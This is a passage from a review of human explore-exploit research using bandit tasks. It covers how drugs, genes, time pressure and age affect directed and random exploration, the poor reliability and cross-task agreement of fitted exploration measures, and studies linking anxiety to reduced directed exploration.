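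This seems to conflict with the finding that children have a larger uncertainty bonus than adults in grid tasks, and with Nussenbaum and colleagues' result that children don't avoid uncertain places as adults do. The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. Suppose a child picks the less familiar arm 55% of the time in both short and long games, while an adult picks it 40% of the time in short games and 55% in long ones. The child picks it more often overall, but only the adult picks it more in long games, where information is more useful. *The structure and development of explore exploit decision making* (2024) supports this interpretation. It found that the same components described the decisions of young people and adults, but younger people were less strategic, more exploratory and more flexible.

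Age differences are weaker evidence than experimental interventions, because people of different ages also differ in memory, schooling and how well they understand instructions. But these other differences would probably affect noise too, so an age difference in directed exploration alone is still informative.

### How consistent the results are

The table combines the results. "None" means that the researchers detected no change.

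| Manipulation or difference | Effect on bonus | Effect on noise | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontopolar stimulation | Lower in long games | None | 25 |
| Atomoxetine | None | Smaller increase in longer games | 22 |
| L-dopa | Lower | None | 31 |
| Haloperidol | None | None | 31 |
| COMT variant (more prefrontal dopamine) | Larger | Higher overall | 116 |
| DARPP-32 variant (stronger dopamine response) | Smaller in one of two analyses | Depends more on total uncertainty | 116 |
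| Time pressure | Lower | Higher | 99 |
| Memory load | Lower | Higher in choices, none in the fit | 25 |
| Larger rewards | None | Lower | 198 |
| Older age (12 to 28) | Larger increase in long games | None | 149 |

Frontopolar stimulation and atomoxetine form the classic pair of opposite results. Both studies used the Horizon task and were among the smallest, and the atomoxetine result contradicted the study's prediction. The case for separate processes would be fragile if it depended on this pair alone. Time pressure provides better evidence because it changed the bonus and noise parameters in opposite directions in a larger sample, which a change in a single exploratory drive would not do.

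The noise column combines different quantities. For the Horizon task, it shows the increase in noise from short to long games. For the gene study, it includes the dependence of noise on total uncertainty, and for the other experiments, it shows overall inconsistency. Larger rewards probably reduced noise by making people more careful, and time pressure probably increased it by making them less careful, so neither result shows that people adjust noise to explore.

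Directed and random exploration can be separate processes and still be correlated. In 277 people who played the Horizon task, Zajkowski and colleagues found that those who showed more directed exploration also tended to show more random exploration (a correlation of 0.29). They suggest that a common drive to explore may set the level of both, even if different brain systems produce them. The correlation could also arise because people differ in how much weight they give to reward.

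## Whether the tasks measure stable and shared traits

Many researchers use bandit tasks to compare people, for example to test whether anxious people explore less. They fit a model to each person's choices and treat the fitted bonus or noise as a property of that person. This makes sense only if someone with a large bonus today also has a large one next month and in other bandit tasks.

### Reliability, agreement and latent factors

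Test-retest reliability measures how well people keep their positions relative to one another when they take the same test twice. It normally lies between 0 and 1. At 0.5, about half of the variation in scores reflects differences between people that last from one session to the next, and the rest reflects measurement error or real change.

A task can show clearly what people do on average and still have low reliability. If everyone raised their bonus by exactly 5 points in the long games of the Horizon task, every experiment would find the effect, but any difference between two people's scores would be measurement error.

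Agreement across tasks, or convergent validity, is the correlation between scores that are supposed to measure the same thing. Measurement error weakens it:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

If two tasks measured exactly the same trait, each with a reliability of 0.5, their scores would therefore correlate at only about 0.5.

A latent factor is an unobserved quantity that could explain why several scores rise and fall together. A score's loading is its correlation with the factor. Researchers use latent factors to separate what several tasks have in common from the errors and peculiarities of each one.

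### Three bandit tasks, six weeks apart

The most thorough test of exploration measures in bandit tasks is *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, by Kristin Witte, Mirko Thalmann and Eric Schulz. Participants played three tasks and repeated them six weeks later: a two-armed bandit with stable and drifting arms, the four-armed restless bandit and the Horizon task. Of the 357 people who took part online in the first session, 236 met the standards for attention and performance, and 175 of these also met them in the second. Each session included three tests of working memory (holding and updating information over a few seconds) and five questionnaires.

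The table gives the reliability of the two main weights in each task. For the Horizon task, each score is the change in a weight between short and long games.

| Measure | Horizon task | Two-armed bandit | Restless bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on uncertainty (directed exploration) | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Weight on estimated value | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The second weight, which the paper calls "value-guided exploration", is roughly the inverse of decision noise. Despite the name, someone with a high weight on value follows the estimates closely and so explores less.

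These reliabilities are poor to moderate. The questionnaires and memory tests all had reliabilities above 0.72. Even the share of trials on which a person switched arms had a reliability of 0.56 to 0.69, higher than that of any fitted weight. The 0.51 is close to the 0.49 that Paunov and colleagues found for uncertainty preference over about ten days, so reliability at this level doesn't seem peculiar to these tasks.

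The Horizon task isolates the effect of game length by subtracting one score from another, which is partly why it compares people less reliably. Suppose the bonus has a reliability of 0.5 in both short and long games, and people's true bonuses in the two correlate at 0.8. Subtraction removes most of the true differences between people, because they are largely the same in both kinds of game, but it combines the errors from both scores. The reliability of the difference is then only 0.17.

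Agreement across tasks was also weak. The next table applies the formula above to the weights on uncertainty.

| Tasks compared | Observed correlation | Highest possible, given the reliabilities | Estimated true correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed and restless | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Horizon and each of the others | 0.12 and 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.31 and 0.43 |

The correction is rough because it treats any real change over six weeks as error. It still suggests that the two-armed and restless bandits are imprecise measures of much the same thing, while the Horizon task measures something rather different.

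The agreement between the first two tasks may partly reflect a habit of repeating the last choice, which can look like a dislike of uncertainty. None of the models had a term for this habit. Paunov and colleagues found it fairly stable between sessions, and people who switched often in one of Witte and colleagues' tasks tended to switch often in the others, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.49. Refitting the models with a repetition term would show how much of the agreement remains.

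### Whether people sought uncertainty at all

In the restless bandit, the average weight on uncertainty was negative in both sessions (−0.41 and −0.47), so people avoided uncertain arms. In the two-armed bandit, it was slightly positive overall but turned negative after the first five choices of a round. The lack of a repetition term could also explain some of this avoidance.

Repetition is a less likely explanation in the Horizon task, where the computer dictates the choices before the first free one. The weight on uncertainty rose from short to long games in both sessions. But in long games it was 0.32 in the first session and −0.15 in the second, which was not reliably different from zero. With these weights, people would choose the less familiar of two equally good-looking arms about 54% of the time in the first session and 48% in the second. The rise therefore came mostly from people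 avoiding the less familiar arm in short games and no longer doing so in long ones.

The other standard Horizon effect, a difference in the weight on value between short and long games, appeared in the first session but not in the second, six weeks later. Since the effect has appeared in many other samples, it may fade with practice or depend on details that Witte and colleagues changed.

They also asked whether exploring would have helped players. In long games with unequal information, they simulated a player who always sampled the less familiar arm on the first free choice, and checked whether the new reward changed which arm had the higher observed average. It never did in either of their two sets of rewards. In the rewards from Zajkowski and colleagues' experiment, it did in 12.5% of rounds. About three quarters of those changes were correct, so the extra sample improved the player's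 judgment in roughly 9% of rounds.

These percentages are low because the gap between the two arms' averages is often large. The less familiar arm has given only one reward, so its next reward must differ from the first by more than twice the gap to reverse the ranking. In the running example, A averages 52 and B has given 48, so B's next reward would have to exceed 56. With a gap of 20 points, the next reward would have to differ from the first by more than 40, which is very unlikely when single rewards have an SD of 8.

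Participants could not know this beforehand, so exploring in the first few games was not necessarily a mistake. But each session had only about 20 such rounds, and people may have noticed that sampling the other arm never helped. In simulations of the other tasks, however, a positive weight on uncertainty raised earnings slightly in the two-armed bandit and strongly in the restless one, although people had a negative weight in the restless task. Drifting rewards, small gaps between arms and noisy payoffs all seem to make exploration more worthwhile.

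### Repairing the measures

For the two-armed bandit, the researchers had used Gershman's hybrid rule, which includes both the value difference between the arms (V) and that difference divided by total uncertainty (V/TU). The two terms were nearly interchangeable on most trials, with average correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. This explains why their recovered weights were strongly negatively correlated (−0.79) in the researchers' simulations. In the first session, V/TU accounted for nearly all the influence of value, and the average weight on V was about zero.

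Fan and colleagues reported no such trade-off in simulations of their version of the task, where the recovered weights matched the true ones almost perfectly. Recovery can depend on which true weights a simulation uses, so checking it for each dataset is safer than relying on an earlier success.

Witte and colleagues dropped the V/TU term from the two-armed model, used only the long games of the Horizon task instead of the difference between long and short games, and combined the tasks into latent factors. The factor model also allowed for correlated errors between weights fitted to the same task, so that a trade-off within one task could not be mistaken for a shared trait.

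These changes worked well for the weight on value. Its reliability in the Horizon task rose from 0.11 to 0.61, and all three tasks contributed about equally to the latent factor, with loadings of 0.60, 0.54 and 0.70. People's scores on the factor correlated at 0.78 across the six weeks, which is high enough to compare individuals.

They worked poorly for the weight on uncertainty. Its reliability in the Horizon task fell from 0.30 to 0.18, so subtraction can't have been the main problem there. A more likely cause is that each person's estimate was based on only about 20 first choices in long games with unequal information. The latent factor had loadings of 0.89 for the restless bandit, 0.44 for the two-armed bandit and 0.14 for the Horizon task. Squaring a loading gives the share of a score's variation that the factor explains, which is 79% for the restless bandit but only 2% for the Horizon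 task, so this "general" factor largely reflects the restless bandit's own measure. The model with both factors also failed to produce a usable solution for the first session, so the researchers could not test whether the directed factor was stable.

In the second session, a model with two factors fitted the data far better than a model with a single exploration factor, which supports the distinction between following value and responding to uncertainty. The two factors still correlated at 0.64.

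Both factors correlated with working memory, at 0.16 for the weight on uncertainty and 0.37 for the weight on value. This means that working memory shares less than 3% of its variation with the first and about 14% with the second. The paper's summary describes these correlations as high and raises the question of whether the tasks measure anything beyond general performance. Memory helps people follow value, but it leaves most of the differences between them unexplained.

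The design may also have made memory matter more than usual. The original Horizon task displays earlier rewards, but the researchers removed this display to keep the tasks comparable, so participants had to remember the rewards. They also used 80 games, while many studies use 160. They acknowledge that both changes could have lowered the task's reliability, although their earlier simulations suggested that 80 games would be enough. The results are therefore better evidence about short, online versions of the Horizon task than about the task in general.

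### Comparisons with a wider range of tasks

Anvari, Billinger and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*, looked for a general tendency to explore in a more varied set of tasks. They tested 678 people, and 254 of them again a month later. The tasks were:

- a five-armed bandit;
- an "alien game", in which players switch ten features of an artwork on or off to find combinations that aliens will pay for;
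- a box-opening task, in which each new box costs a little and the player keeps the best prize found;
- a sampling task, in which players try two buttons for free before choosing one for real;
- an "observe or bet" task, in which players either see which colour a light turns or bet on the colour without seeing it.

The researchers took seven behavioural measures from these tasks, such as how often people switched arms or how many boxes they opened, and added four questionnaire measures.

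People were fairly consistent within each task, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.69 over the month. But only two correlations between different tasks were reliable (0.17 and 0.23), and both linked the bandit to how many features people changed at a time in the alien game. For most other pairs, the researchers could rule out a correlation as large as 0.2. The best statistical model had no general exploration factor.

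Measurement error alone can't explain the weak correlation between the sampling task and "observe or bet". The two tasks look very similar, since both let people gather information before they commit, but their observed correlation is below 0.2. Correcting for their reliabilities of 0.47 and 0.54 still puts the true correlation below about 0.4.

Small studies of these two tasks have found opposite results. In a pilot with 38 people, Anvari and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 between the tasks, while an earlier group had found −0.33 with 56 people. Both correlations were statistically significant, but the large sample supported neither. Two earlier papers had also cast doubt on a general tendency to explore. *Foraging, exploration, or search?* reports a lack of agreement between a foraging task, a bandit task and a task of choosing from a pool of applicants. *Individual differences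 in exploring versus exploiting and links to delay discounting* reports little evidence of a stable tendency to explore in three of its studies.

Witte and colleagues did find shared factors, probably because their tasks were much more alike. They used model weights, whereas Anvari and colleagues counted behaviour, but that can't be the main reason the results differ, because a simple count of switches was also consistent across the three bandits. People who switch often in one bandit seem to switch often in others, but they don't necessarily open more boxes or sample more buttons.

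A person may not show the same uncertainty bonus in two tasks, even when the tasks have the same structure. Anvari and colleagues cite the comparison of spatial and abstract search, in which the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.43 for people's decision noise but only 0.18 for their uncertainty bonus.

Jach, Cools and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in information demand have a low dimensional structure*, reached a more positive conclusion. They gave 820 people nine tasks involving the demand for information and 15 personality measures. The tasks shared a single dimension, which ran from directed exploration to random exploration.

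Witte and colleagues' two factors, directed exploration and the weight on value, were positively correlated rather than opposed. They see this as a conflict, but it may be only a difference in labels. A high weight on value means little noise, so the correlation means that people who respond more to uncertainty tend to choose less randomly, which is what Jach and colleagues found. Zajkowski and colleagues found the opposite, a positive correlation between directed and random exploration, but their study compared changes between short and long games, which measure something else.

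The two studies' findings on personality also conflict less than they appear to. Witte and colleagues found no reliable link between their factors and self-reported curiosity or openness. Personality did predict where people fell on Jach and colleagues' dimension, but openness and the enjoyment of exploring were not among the best predictors. The best predictors were the enjoyment of thinking hard, thrill seeking, tolerance of stress, extraversion and behavioural inhibition (a tendency to hold back in the face of possible threats), none of which Witte and colleagues measured.

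Weak links between tasks and questionnaires are common in related fields too. In research on risk taking, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* reports that behavioural measures are much less stable over time than self-reports.

### Anxiety and directed exploration

Researchers have tried to link anxiety to directed exploration more often than they have any other trait. The link could plausibly be positive or negative, because anxious people may both want information about uncertain options and dislike them.

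The largest study, by Fan and colleagues, had 985 participants across two experiments. They extracted four factors from the answers to two anxiety questionnaires: somatic (physical) anxiety, cognitive anxiety (worry and rumination), negative affect and low self-esteem. Only somatic anxiety had consistent effects. People who scored one SD above average on it gave relative uncertainty less weight, by 0.070 in the first experiment (p = 0.034) and 0.050 in the second (p = 0.032). The average weights were 0.137 and 0.209, so these are reductions of about a half and a quarter. People with more somatic anxiety also followed the difference in value more closely, by around 15% in each experiment (p < 0.001 in both).

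The p-values for directed exploration are weak evidence on their own, because the researchers tested four factors against three kinds of exploration without correcting for the number of tests. The replication makes the result more convincing, because if there were no real link, the second experiment would have had only about a 2.5% chance of producing a significant result in the same direction. Replication was necessary because the first experiment also linked negative affect to more directed exploration, with a smaller p-value of 0.003, and that link disappeared in the second experiment (p = 0.66).

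Smith, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Levels of Directed Exploration and Reflective Thinking*, tested 416 people with the Horizon task and also found less directed exploration in those with more anxiety and depression. But part of the effect came from anxious people choosing the less familiar arm more often in short games, which reduces the difference between long and short games. Fan and colleagues' anxious participants, by contrast, were less drawn to uncertain arms, so the two studies report "lower directed exploration" for partly opposite behaviour.

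*Directed exploration is elevated in affective disorders* (Li, Lavalley and colleagues, 2024) compared 61 people with anxiety or depressive disorders with 58 healthy people. Everyone played the Horizon task twice while wearing a breathing mask, once normally and once with a resistance that made inhaling harder and caused moderate anxiety. The patients' directed exploration fell from 5.7 points to 4.9 with the resistance (p = 0.039), while the healthy group's did not change. The evidence that patients explored more than healthy people without the resistance is weaker than the title suggests. The paper's summary reports p = 0.039 for this difference, but in the results that is the p-value for the patients' drop under resistance, and the overall difference between the groups was not significant.

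An experimental change is better evidence of cause than a correlation, and the drop in the uncertainty bonus agrees with Fan and colleagues' result for physical symptoms. But laboured breathing also distracts people, and other demands on attention, such as a memory task, lower the bonus too.

*Reviewing explore/exploit decision-making as a transdiagnostic target for psychosis, depression, and anxiety* (2024) covers six studies of anxiety. Three used ordinary bandits and found more exploration in anxious people, while the other three used foraging, Horizon or volatile bandit tasks and found less. Because such tasks agree poorly with one another, this split is not surprising, and it need not mean that anxiety has two opposite effects.

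### What low reliability does to these links

Low reliability makes a real link look smaller and makes it harder to detect. Suppose the true correlation between somatic anxiety and the uncertainty bonus is −0.20, and the anxiety questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8. The table shows the expected observed correlation and the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting it.

| Reliability of the bonus | Expected correlation | People needed |
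|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (perfect) | −0.18 | 240 |
| 0.51 (two-armed or restless bandit) | −0.13 | 480 |
| 0.30 (Horizon task) | −0.10 | 820 |

By this standard, each of Fan and colleagues' experiments was just large enough, while Smith and colleagues had about half the people they needed and Li and colleagues about a seventh. A study of 100 or 200 people that finds no link is therefore weak evidence that none exists. That applies to Witte and colleagues' own null result for anxiety, although combining several tasks into factors should have helped.

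Small studies that find a link tend to overestimate it. With 56 people, as in Paunov and colleagues' experiment, a correlation must reach about 0.26 to be significant, which is twice the expected value in the second row. Their correlation of −0.32 between current anxiety and uncertainty preference is therefore probably too strong, even if its direction is right.

A third variable, unlike random error, can create a link that holds up in repeated large samples. Witte and colleagues suggest working memory, because people with more anxiety and depression did worse on the memory tests (a correlation of −0.24) and people with better memory had higher weights on uncertainty (0.16). If memory were the only connection, the correlation between anxiety and the weight on uncertainty would be about −0.24 × 0.16, or −0.04, which is too small for any of these studies to detect. Poorer memory should also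 make anxious people follow value less closely, but Fan and colleagues found that they followed it more closely.

It is also unclear whether a smaller bonus harms anxious people in these tasks. Fan and colleagues describe reduced exploration as a possible risk factor for anxiety disorders, since people who avoid uncertain options never learn that those options are safe. But when Witte and colleagues simulated players on that study's rewards, a larger weight on uncertainty did not increase earnings. The anxious participants seem to have lost nothing by exploring less, so a task in which avoidance leaves people worse off would be a better test of Fan and colleagues' idea.
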